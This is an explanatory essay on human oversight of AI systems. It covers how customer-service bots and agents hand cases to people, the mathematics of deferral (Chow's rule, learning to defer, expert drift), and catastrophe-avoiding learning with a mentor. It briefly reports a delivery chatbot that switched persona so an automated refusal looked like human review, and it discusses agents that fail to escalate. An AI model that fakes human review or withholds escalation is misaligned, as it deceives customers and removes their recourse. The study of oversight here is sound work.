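# What happens to oversight when AI systems can no longer hand cases to a human

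## What an escalation path does and the ways it can be removed

Many AI systems decide most of the cases that reach them and pass the rest to a person. A customer-service chatbot transfers a caller to staff. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user, asks before it deletes files, and a driverless taxi calls a remote helper when it cannot get past a blocked road. Regulators and companies call such arrangements part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk that needs action.

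A refund dispute described in Elliott (2025), *Travelers are lost in an AI maze*, shows what a human reviewer adds. Leah Davidson returned an iPhone 11 to a third-party seller on Amazon and had a receipt proving delivery, but the seller said the box was empty and refused to refund the $319. Amazon's automated customer service sent Davidson between departments without resolving the dispute. Davidson got the money after a human reviewed the case, although what happened to the phone remained unknown.

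The reviewer decided the claim without establishing the truth. The receipt and the seller's word conflicted, so someone with the authority to spend $319 on incomplete evidence had to decide. Without that person, the bot has the same two pieces of evidence and no better way to choose between them. It can pay, refuse, or leave the claim open, which to the customer looks much like a refusal.

An escalation path is the route by which a case reaches a person with the authority and information to decide it. A handoff is the passing of one case along that path. Fallback is broader and covers whatever happens when the system does not decide a case itself, whether a person takes over, another model takes over, or everything stops. Abstention is when the system stops or declines to act and passes the case to nobody.

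Tests of customer-service agents make similar distinctions. The grading instructions in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) have separate verdicts for an agent that correctly transferred the user to a human and one that correctly said there was no path to a resolution. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into checkable rules, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the user to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, or promises that a human will make contact. Giving out a phone number does not count, presumably because the user then has to start again. The first paper's grading instructions do not treat "I'm connecting you with a representative" as a false claim when the agent has no transfer tool. This is reasonable in a simulation, but in a live service it would leave the customer waiting for a transfer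 that never happens.

### Who starts a handoff, and what triggers it

The system, the user or a supervisor can start a handoff, and each catches different mistakes. The system hands off only the cases it registers as doubtful or risky, so it misses its confident errors. Users notice errors that hurt them but have little reason to report errors in their favour. A supervisor can interrupt to stop either kind, if they are watching and understand what is on the screen.

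*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) reports that most escalations from Fin, a customer-service agent made by the software company Intercom, now come from users writing in ordinary language rather than pressing a button. Software therefore has to work out whether a message such as "this is useless, who do I talk to" is a request for a person. Some users choose between a chatbot and a person before the conversation starts. In a survey of 400 people for *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), respondents' accounts suggested that chatbots are quicker to reach but resolve fewer requests.

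System-started handoffs need a trigger, and the simplest is a fixed rule or counter. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends escalating when an agent exceeds a limit on retries, and before high-risk actions such as large refunds. These rules don't require an estimate of whether the agent is right, so a $2,000 refund, for example, goes to a person even if the agent has every detail correct.

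A system with a confidence threshold hands a case to a person when its estimated probability of being right falls below a set level. Where to set that level depends on how much harm an error would do compared with the value of the person's time, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) centres on this trade-off. It also depends on calibration, the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right. In practice, builders often use a stand-in for that probability. The worked example in freeCodeCamp's *How to build an AI support agent* escalates a ticket when the top search result scores below a set minimum. This approach is appealing because a person can read the escalation function once and know exactly which conditions send a ticket to staff. But a document can match a question closely and still give the wrong answer.

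Fin uses a trained router, a small model that chooses between escalating, offering to escalate and letting the bot carry on. Yarullin's team trained theirs on 4 million examples, and it chose correctly 97.4% of the time on the evaluation set. That figure does not separate missed handoffs, where the system decides a case that should have gone to a person, from needless handoffs, where it sends a person a case it would have decided correctly. The two errors do very different damage. The router handles about 90% of cases. The rest, mostly very long or complex conversations, go to a large language model, which decides whether the customer gets a human.

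The last trigger is a language model's own decision to involve a human. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents a tool called ask_human, which they can call at any time. Another language model plays the human to keep the answers repeatable. If this is the only trigger, an agent that never registers doubt won't ask for help. Operators can also switch this trigger off and leave others on. For example, Intercom's *Fin Agent API* includes a mode in which Fin cannot itself decide to hand over to a human, but escalation rules can still match.

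*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service system that combines model judgement with coded rules. A language model reads each message and signals whether the conversation seems to need a person, while ordinary code tracks clarifying questions and requests for a human across turns. The model can only propose a handoff at this stage, and the rules decide whether it is appropriate. If the conversation continues, a second model stage reads the retrieved help articles and any matching business rules, then chooses to answer, ask for clarification or hand off, within limits set in code. As a result, a single keyword does not trigger a handoff, and the bot cannot keep asking clarifying questions indefinitely.

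The system resets its stored state when the topic changes so that one issue doesn't affect the handling of another. A customer whose complaint covers two topics might therefore have to establish twice that they need a human. Reviewers judged 89.52% of sampled live sessions accurate, against 79.00% for the older system. But Wu and colleagues had not yet comprehensively labelled whether the system chose the right action at each turn, and the gain is little help in judging whether the right customers reached a person.

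### What the path is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person inside an automated process, and criticizes policymakers for rarely saying which they have in mind. Discussions of escalation paths are similarly vague about their purpose. This section separates five functions, because an operator can lose some and keep the others.

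The most obvious function of an escalation path is to let a human correct the case. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to charge people with fraud and, if they did not respond, to begin taking their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the alleged frauds were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but on its face the comparison supports having a reviewer, while showing that human review falls far short of guaranteeing a correct decision.

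Operators also learn about problems from handoffs. If forty empty-box disputes about the same seller reach staff in a week, somebody should look at the seller or the bot. OpenAI gives this as a reason for human intervention early in a deployment, when it helps expose failures and unusual cases. A system that decides everything itself may still keep logs, but someone has to search them to find the problems.

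An escalation path also provides recourse, an affected person's ability to have a decision reviewed and changed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes safeguards that let people subject to significant automated decisions obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. Recourse has value even if the review confirms the original decision. It can also bring in facts that the person knows but that never entered the system, which a better model cannot do alone.

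Somebody must also be able to stop or change the system. The support agent who approves a refund usually cannot switch off the bot or rewrite its refund policy, so the escalation path must also reach an engineer or manager who can. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch many cases and redesign or retrain the system. A company can have many people doing real-time oversight and nobody doing systemic oversight.

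Finally, people who settle hard cases produce corrected examples for retraining. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, support staff who receive a handoff see the customer's question, the bot's attempted answer and the help articles it retrieved. If the right article was retrieved but ranked too low, the staff member marks it, and the case becomes a training example with one correct article and seven plausible wrong ones. If no article covers the question, the case goes to the people who maintain the help pages. Wu and colleagues trained their ranking model on historical cases in the same format, using a larger model's scores as a guide. In a test of only 37 held-out questions, the number with the right article ranked first rose from 21 to 28 (56.76% to 75.68%).

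Average accuracy reflects the correction of cases directly. It can hold steady for a long while after the other functions have gone.

### How paths disappear

An operator can delete the path. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The path can also disappear for part of the day, when no staff are available. By design, Fin will not answer some questions, such as those about personal medical dosing, and its help page advises businesses to route them to staff. The page warns that when no teammate is online, customers get a refusal "with no fallback".

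An operator can also keep the path to a human but make it hard to find. China Daily reports that the option to switch to a human is often hard to find in Chinese online retail, and that consumers there filed 6,969 complaints about automated after-sales service in 2024, up 56.3% on the year before. The increase is weak evidence about how any one service behaves, because complaints also rise with the number of chatbots. According to SpaceDaily, the Dutch data protection authority has a similar worry that chatbots are becoming the main point of contact while it gets harder to reach a person. Companies have a financial incentive to hide the path. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on access to human customer service, notes that a chatbot saves the company money and takes up the customer's time. A hidden path still corrects some cases, but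 mostly those of people who persist, as Davidson did. In the operator's records, customers who give up look much like customers whose problem went away.

Third, the case can go to another model. Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes a product that moves a stuck task to a stronger model, for instance after the first has made the same tool call with the same arguments three times. The vendor and many researchers call this escalation. It can work well for correcting mistakes. On the coding tasks in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a cheap model scored 85 alone and between 94 and 96 when a stronger one took over partway through. For a coding task, that may be all anyone wanted. In Davidson's dispute, a stronger model might also have reached the right answer, but it would not by itself have given the customer anyone to argue with or shown the pattern to somebody able to change the refund policy.

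Overload can make an escalation path useless even while the path still exists. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users of AI agents who face one approval prompt after another (a request to permit the agent's next action) until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Remote helpers for driverless cars face a similar problem when many vehicles call at once. Unnecessary handoffs add to the overload. According to Fin's help page for businesses, broad escalation instructions raise the load on staff, and most customers accept an offer of a human even when the bot could have resolved the matter. Adding escalation triggers to improve safety can therefore weaken human review.

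The path can also remain in name only, with a reviewer who cannot change anything. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do it. The ICO found something close to this among employers that score job applicants automatically. In one of its case studies, a manager is told to review every score but only glances at candidates marked "red" before rejecting them, and the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The manager had the power to decide otherwise but did not use it, partly, it seems, because of the volume of applications, so the example falls between overload and a path in name only. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the reviewer must consider the relevant information and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.

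There may be no reviewer at all. That Privacy Guy's *Bolt's ChatBot Runs Amok*, a single blogger's account, describes a delivery company's chatbot that acknowledged a missing food item, refused a refund twice, and changed persona between messages so that an automated refusal looked like human review. Faking human review is arguably worse than openly removing it, because a customer who believes a person has already looked at the case has less reason to keep asking.

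### Acting anyway or stopping

Without an escalation path, a system that cannot settle a case can only act on its best guess or stop.

When a system acts on a case it should have handed to a human, the work continues but the failure is hidden. A wrong refund decision looks like a right one in the records, and the same model will make the same mistake on the next similar case. *Act or Escalate?* warns of errors that spread at scale when an agent does not escalate. The damage may go unnoticed until someone outside the system adds it up.

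When the bot stops, the customer knows the claim hasn't moved, the operator can count the stop if the system records it, and nobody has yet taken a step that needs undoing. That makes stopping the safer default where a wrong action would be hard to reverse. But it still favours the seller, because a claim that never moves amounts to a refusal without reasons, which harms the customer and costs the seller nothing. An operator who judges the bot by how many conversations it resolves will also see every stop as a defect, and will be tempted to tune the bot towards guessing.

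How much harm it does for an agent to stop depends on who has to deal with the case next. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* says that an agent can halt on failure and transfer control back to the user. For a coding agent, this is a real handoff because the programmer owns the code and can decide what to do with it. A refund bot that does the same is in effect abstaining, because the customer cannot approve the refund.

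## The mathematics of deciding when to defer

A system that can reach a person must choose whether to decide each case or hand it off. The standard mathematics of that choice comes from pattern recognition, the field that built machines to read printed characters. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a machine that can either classify a pattern or reject it, leaving rejects to a slower process such as human review.

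### Chow's rule and the escalation threshold

Chow's rule needs two prices. Let *r* be the cost of having a person review a case and *e* the cost of a wrong decision, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the system has probability *p* of being right, deciding the case itself costs (1 − *p*) × *e* on average, while handing it off costs *r*. Handing off is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *e* is greater than *r*. Dividing by *e* and rearranging gives the rule:

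hand off when *p* < 1 − *r*/*e*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. For example, if a review costs 1 and an error costs 4, then *r*/*e* is 1/4 and the system should hand off any case where its chance of being right is below 75%. At 90%, the expected cost of deciding is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the cost of a review, so the system decides. At 60%, the expected cost is 1.6, so it hands off. At 75%, both options have an expected cost of 1.

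If an error costs as much as a hundred reviews, the threshold is 99%. The threshold approaches 100% as errors get more expensive. The formula is hard to apply to a mistake that nobody can undo, because such a mistake may have no sensible price. Reviews can also be too expensive to use. A bot that must either pay or refuse a claim is right at least half the time if it picks the more likely option, so the expected cost of deciding is at most half the cost of an error. If a review costs more than that, the bot should never hand off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, notes the same limit.

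The system only needs to determine which side of the threshold *p* falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case where the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, which puts the threshold at 80%. The decision is then the same whether *p* is 88% or 96%.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose an operator raises the threshold from 75% to 76% and an extra 2% of all cases go to staff. The system gave its answers in those cases about a 75% chance of being right, so about a quarter of them would have been wrong, and the automated errors fall by about half a percentage point. Adding up such steps across all thresholds gives the error rate of the automated decisions, so an operator could audit the system without checking any answers. This works only if the system's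 probabilities are correct.

### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose the system reports 90% confidence on 200 disputed returns but is right on only 60% of them. The threshold is 75%, so the system decides all 200 itself. Each decision costs 1.6 on average, where a handoff would have cost 1, so the system wastes the cost of 120 reviews. It also gets 80 cases wrong, and each is recorded as a confident decision. Underconfidence wastes money too. If the system reports 70% confidence on cases that it gets right 95% of the time, each goes to a review that costs 1 when deciding would have cost 0.2. Staff see only the needless handoffs, because the cases that the system wrongly keeps never reach their queue.

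When the reported and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the system loses an extra *e* times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. That distance is never greater than the gap between the two probabilities, so the extra loss on a case is at most *e*, the loss from an error, times the error in the confidence. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a bound of this kind for language-model agents and concludes that better calibration is worth more than a cleverer handoff rule. Shaikh is mainly concerned about answers that are confidently wrong.

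An operator can sometimes correct for overconfidence by moving the threshold. If Chow's rule sets the threshold at 75%, and cases reported at 90% are right 75% of the time, the operator can set the threshold at 90%. This doesn't work if the cases reported at 90% include address changes that the system gets right 97% of the time and disputed returns that it gets right 60% of the time. No single threshold separates the two, so the operator needs either a better confidence estimate or different thresholds for different kinds of case. The formula also gives only the level at which a system should hand off, and the level at which a particular language model does so has to be measured.

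### Comparing the model with the expert

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability *h*, a handoff costs *r* + (1 − *h*) × *e*, and by the same algebra as before, the threshold becomes *h* − *r*/*e*. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

The reviewer's accuracy also differs between cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on a form of the disease without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the model should still decide them itself. It should also hand over more of the cases that the doctor knows well.

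Madras and colleagues called their approach learning to defer: training a model together with a rule that says which cases it decides and which go to an expert. They score the whole system. For each training case let *s* be 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if it passes the case on. The joint loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the sum over all cases of

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the expert's loss)

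Madras and colleagues proved that if the expert's loss is the same on every case, deciding when to defer reduces to Chow's older problem, in which every rejection carries a fixed penalty. Chow's problem is therefore a special case of deferral in which it doesn't matter who the expert is.

In one of their experiments, they used data on US criminal defendants to train a model to predict reoffending, and paired it with a simulated judge, a second neural network that had an extra fact about each defendant. They then made the judge inconsistent by flipping its answers with 30% probability for defendants younger than average. The judge was now less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two still beat either alone, because the system learned to defer mostly on the older defendants, where the judge was reliable. An operator who drops the human because the model is more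 accurate on average can therefore end up with more errors.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the problem in its simplest form by counting mistakes. The system's error rate is the probability that it keeps a case and the model is wrong, plus the probability that it defers a case and the expert is wrong. Each case adds to only one of these, so the rule that minimises the total is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

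This rule compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's, not with a fixed threshold. A model that is 55% sure should keep the case if the expert would be right half the time, and a model that is 95% sure should hand over to an expert who would be right 98% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a charge for the expert's time, which shifts the comparison by that amount. Because the expert may have information that the system lacks, such as a conversation with the patient, the system must estimate how often the expert is right on cases that look like this one to the system, which is difficult.

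### The "defer" class and what consistency means

A computer cannot easily train on a count of mistakes. A small change to the model usually leaves the count where it was, so there is no slope for the training procedure to follow. Researchers use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more label. A network that sorts images into ten classes gets eleven outputs, and the system defers when the eleventh is the largest. The outputs are turned into shares that add up to 1, and the loss on each training case is

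−log(share of the correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

The second term is zero when the expert was wrong, so the network just learns the correct label. When the expert was right, raising the "defer" share also lowers the loss, so "defer" competes with the correct label.

At the minimum, each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + *h*, and the "defer" share is *h* divided by 1 + *h*, where *h* is again the expert's chance of being right. This gives the right rule because every share has the same denominator, so the largest share belongs to whichever of the model and the expert is more likely to be right. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time. In a hard case with two possible labels at 60% and 40%, the label shares are 0.32 and 0.21 and the "defer" share is 0.47, so the system defers. In an easy case with labels at 98% and 2%,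 the label shares are 0.52 and 0.01 and the "defer" share is still 0.47, so the model decides.

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the real loss to its minimum. Plausible-looking losses can fail this test. Mozannar and Sontag extended an earlier loss from Madras and colleagues to many classes and showed that the extended loss was not consistent. On one image task, a model trained with it learned never to defer. The model's training loss fell towards zero as it fitted the training images, while the expert's loss stayed constant, so keeping every case looked best.

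*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, small enough to check by hand, in which a natural surrogate loss leads to the wrong expert. The system picks an expert and also decides whether to request extra information for that expert. Expert 1 has a cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it. Expert 2 has a cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 without the information. The surrogate scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. Minimizing this score selects expert 2, because expert 1's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option that nobody would use.

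Consistency is a guarantee only for unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) discuss a further property, realizable consistency, which means that if some model of the kind being trained could achieve zero loss, minimising the surrogate should find one that does. The 2020 loss lacks this property, but Mao and colleagues construct losses that have it for systems with several experts. None of these guarantees applies if the expert changes after training.

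### Training together or adding a router

The alternative to joint training is to finish the model first and add a router afterwards. This suits a company that buys its language model and cannot retrain it. Mao and colleagues call joint training single-stage and this alternative two-stage.

The simplest router puts two cut-offs on the trained model's score. The system answers no below the lower cut-off, answers yes above the upper one, and passes on the cases in between. Madras and colleagues found that this performed much like joint training when the simulated expert was highly accurate. However, it could not adjust for the inconsistent judge, because it used only the score and so had to treat older and younger defendants with the same score alike.

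A better router uses a second model to estimate from the case itself how likely the expert is to be right, and compares that estimate with the first model's confidence. This method is also consistent. Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model learns without regard to the expert, and so uses some of its limited capacity on cases the expert will take anyway. They illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can draw only a straight line between classes. A line fitted to both groups fits neither, but if the expert handles one group, the line can fit the other.

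In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat the two-model router by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06). The gain in these trials came from letting the model neglect cases that the expert got right. It appeared only when Mozannar and Sontag set the weight on learning the correct label to zero for those cases, and it disappeared with more ordinary weights.

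With neural networks and real images, the joint system's advantage was smaller, about one percentage point on average in a ten-class task, although it grew when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, the joint system was right 70.12% of the time and the two-model router 62.33%. In a test where the expert's answers came from records of human annotators, the joint system scored 96.29% and the router 95.09%. However, the joint system sent more than twice as many images to the human, about 48% compared with 21%, and the loss function included no penalty for the annotator's time.

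### Removing the human from a system built around one

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. The model gets 98% of the easy cases right and 60% of the hard ones. A human gets 90% of the hard ones right. If the system defers all the hard cases to the human, the model makes 16 errors and the human makes 20, for a total of 36.

Without the human, the model decides every case. It still makes 16 errors on the easy cases but makes 80 on the hard ones, for a total of 96. Overall accuracy falls from 96.4% to 90.4%, which might look tolerable, but for people with hard cases the chance of a wrong decision rises from one in ten to four in ten.

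Joint training can make accuracy fall further when the human is removed. Suppose it left the model no better than a coin toss on the hard cases, because the human was going to take them. Nobody notices while the human is there, since the model never decides those cases. Once the human is gone, the model gets 100 of the 200 wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors on 800 easy cases | Errors on 200 hard cases | Total |
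|---|---|---|---|
| Human takes the hard cases | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Human removed | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| Human removed, model had neglected the hard cases | 16 | 100 | 116 |

The last row is a supposition, and a slightly unfair one, because neglecting hard cases normally has some benefit. If it raised the model's accuracy on easy cases from 98% to 99%, the system would make only 28 errors with the human and 108 without. The neglect would then prevent 8 errors while the human was present but add 12 once the human left, compared with the 96 made by a model that had learned the hard cases too. Madras and colleagues describe a way to limit this by blocking the deferral rule's training signal from reaching the predictor, so that the predictor stays good by itself. An operator who expects to cut staff later, or whose staff go home at night, has a reason to accept slightly lower joint accuracy in exchange.

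Removing the human can also leave the deferral rule running with nobody to decide the cases it defers. The system then makes only 16 errors, but 200 people get no decision because it abstains on their cases. If the operator reports accuracy only on decided cases, the figure rises to 98%.

Suppose each error in the example costs as much as four reviews. The system with a human then costs the equivalent of 200 + 36 × 4 = 344 reviews, and the system without one costs 96 × 4 = 384. Keeping the human is cheaper, but only by 40 reviews. If an error cost as much as three reviews, the totals would be 308 and 288, and removing the human would be cheaper even though errors would nearly triple. The decision therefore depends heavily on who sets the cost of an error and whether they include the cost to the customer.

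Even when a human is available, good overall performance can hide who bears the mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap between how often systems wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive and how often they wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 for a system that combined the two by comparing their confidences. Adding the fairer expert roughly doubled the classifier's gap because the result depends on which cases the expert gets.

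### Experts who tire, change or go off shift

The example assumes a human who is right 90% of the time at any hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule depends on time, comparing the model's chance of being right with the expert's chance at that moment. The main version feeds the expert's most recent known result into a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next.

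Mou and colleagues tested the method on images with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. For the annotator with the sharpest decline, the method reached 93.70% accuracy, compared with 90.38% for a standard system that ignored time. The gains for the other two were about 2 points and 1 point. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although with 200 answers each, the smallest gain was too noisy to confirm. Chest X-ray tests also showed an improvement, but the researchers had amplified the expert's drift in those tests to make the methods easier to tell apart. Nobody has yet tried the method with working clinicians.

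In the 1,000-case example, suppose one error counts as much as four reviews and the human is right 90% of the time. The system then defers any case where the model's chance of being right is below 65%, so the hard cases, at 60%, go to the human. If the human tires and their accuracy drifts down to 80%, the threshold falls to 55% and the system keeps every hard case. That leads to 96 errors, compared with 56 if the hard cases still went to the tired human. Keeping them still gives the lower total under the formula, equivalent to 384 reviews rather than 424. So if an operator overloads reviewers until they do worse, the rule sends them fewer cases. Shorter shifts or more staff might be better, but the rule doesn't include those options.

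The system may also fail to detect when the human expert recovers. It learns whether the expert was right only from the cases it defers, so it gets no new evidence once it stops deferring. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also warn that letting the model take over from a tired expert can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong, and they say experts should remain able to override it. If the human is removed completely, the problem is permanent, because there are no new human answers to show what the operator has lost.

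*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) deals with experts whose availability changes. On each case, the system receives a list of available experts and either answers or passes the case to one of them. It then receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. To keep learning about the others, it sometimes picks an option at random, so on some live cases it uses an option that it estimates to be worse.

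Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Under their assumptions, regret grows no faster than the number of cases to the power two-thirds, so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. The bound on that average falls slowly, by about tenfold for a thousand times as many cases. The guarantee also compares the system only with rules that have the same list of experts. When the list is empty, the system can only pick a label. The formulation doesn't let it wait for an expert, so that option would have to be added.

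### Asking for information instead of a decision

All of these rules give the whole decision to one party. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can waste what the other party knows. The paper's example has four possible answers and two facts that together determine the right one. In a hospital, the machine might have the patient's vital signs and the physician might have the patient's own account. Each fact narrows the four answers to two, so the machine and the physician are each right half the time on their own. No way of choosing between them can improve on that, but a model given both facts is right every time.

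In a method called learning to ask, the system has an ordinary model and an enriched model that also takes an expert's input, which can be a diagnosis, a test result or a written note. If the expert has time for only a tenth of the cases, the best rule is to ask about the tenth where the input would reduce the expected loss most. These are not always the cases where the model is least sure. If the model is at 50% and the physician has nothing to add, asking wastes the physician's time.

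Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, take a similar approach to answers that are wrong in a predictable way. A weather forecaster who always predicts temperatures a few degrees too high looks like a poor expert if the system must adopt the forecast unchanged, but the forecast becomes useful once the system learns to subtract the error. The paper's method simultaneously learns how to correct an expert and whether to consult them, because an expert can look worthless until the system has learned the correction.

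There is a strong case for asking people when accuracy is the goal, but asking does not hand them the decision. The physician who supplies a history may never learn what the system concluded, and an expert whose answers the system adjusts has even less control. An operator could adopt either method, consult people more often than before and get better results, yet no longer have anyone with the authority to decide.

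### When the expert is another model

Nothing in the mathematics requires the expert to be human. Madras and colleagues said at the outset that the outside decision-maker could be a person or a company's proprietary model, and Mao and colleagues define an expert as a human or a pre-trained model. Mou and colleagues complain that most earlier methods ignore what is distinctive about people and would apply just as well to a black-box API (a paid connection to someone else's software).

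Shaikh applies the same theory to a system with no human. As a small "junior" model writes an answer, it estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and hands the task to a stronger "senior" model if the estimate falls too low. At the end of the answer, the threshold is the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error, the same formula as for a fallible human reviewer. In a simple version of the rule, the threshold is higher earlier on, because finishing the answer also takes computing time. Shaikh tested this on coding tasks with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that could call one of 7 billion. Handing over midway gave better results for the same cost than deciding only once the answer was complete.

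Now suppose an operator replaces the human in the 1,000-case example with a model that is also right on 90% of the hard cases. The system still makes 36 errors, but if a call to the new model costs a twentieth of a human review, the total cost falls from 344 to 154. The threshold also rises from 65% to about 89%, so the system would defer more often in a more varied set of cases. The operator could truthfully report more escalations, lower costs and the same accuracy.

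None of those figures would show that customers had lost recourse, or that there were no longer staff who might spot a pattern in the hard cases. The 20 errors may also differ in kind, which the loss doesn't measure. A human's mistakes might be scattered, while a model might make the same mistake every time a certain type of receipt appears, and repeat it when the customer asks for another look.

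An operator could try to put the missing items into the loss. The formulation that Mao and colleagues use allows almost any cost for using each expert, so that cost could include a penalty for every decision that no person can change. But somebody would have to choose the size of the penalty, because it can't be estimated from a record of right and wrong answers. Nobody has to choose a penalty under a fixed rule that sends every contested refusal, whatever the model's confidence, to a person with the power to reverse it.

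## Why irreversible mistakes make help necessary

The cost-based rules for deferral assign every error a numerical penalty and add the penalties up. This works for a wrongly refused refund, which the company can pay later, but it works badly for a fatal surgical error or a car crash, because a system cannot make up for the loss by performing well afterwards.

Most mathematical guarantees about learning allow the total number of mistakes to keep growing. In online learning, an agent meets one case after another, acts on each, and improves as it goes. The standard guarantee is that its average regret, the extra loss per step compared with the best fixed rule, shrinks towards zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million fits this pattern, because its share of mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1% even though the number rises tenfold. Such agents learn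 essentially by trying every action and keeping what works.

Suppose a single mistake can cause permanent failure. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step safely has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 steps, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, it would need to be about 99.999% safe on each one.

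Getting safer with practice may not be enough either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. Over 1,000 steps the average risk is only about 0.65%, and it keeps falling as steps are added. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all 1,000 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 1,000/1,001, or 1 in 1,001.

### A model in which the agent can ask

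Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that receives an input *x* at each step and either takes an action *y* or asks a mentor. The payoff, μ(*x*, *y*), is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The objective is to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. "Catastrophe" means any irreparable harm, so it includes a serious medical error as well as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

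The mentor follows a fixed rule π. When the agent asks, it sees the mentor's action π(*x*) for that input and takes it. On all other steps it gets no feedback, and it never observes the payoffs. This is fairly realistic, since a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and survives does not find out whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 30%.

Regret in this model compares the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe with the agent's. With ∏ meaning "multiply over all *T* steps", it is

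∏ μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − ∏ μ(*x*, *y*)

The aim is for this total, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the job gets longer. Risk can only accumulate during a job, but the agent knows *T* in advance and can be more careful on longer jobs, so regret can be lower for a job of a million steps than for one of a thousand. An agent that asked at every step would have no regret, so the model also requires the share of steps on which it asks to approach zero.

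In their 2025 conference presentation, Plaut and colleagues took the logarithm of each product before subtracting. This matters when the mentor is also in trouble. If the mentor has a 1% chance of surviving and the agent 0.01%, the plain difference is less than one percentage point, but the difference in logarithms reflects that the agent is a hundred times less likely to survive.

The agent also needs some way to use an answer on more than one case. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: if the mentor's action was right for one input, it is nearly as good for a similar one. In symbols, for any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

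|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

The first term is the chance of safety if the agent takes the mentor's action for the current case. The second is the chance of safety if it takes the mentor's action from the other case instead. The constant *L* limits how quickly the difference between these chances can grow as the cases get further apart. If *L* is 0.5 and the cases are 0.02 apart, using the action from the other case lowers the chance of safety by at most one percentage point.

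### Why asking rarely fails in general

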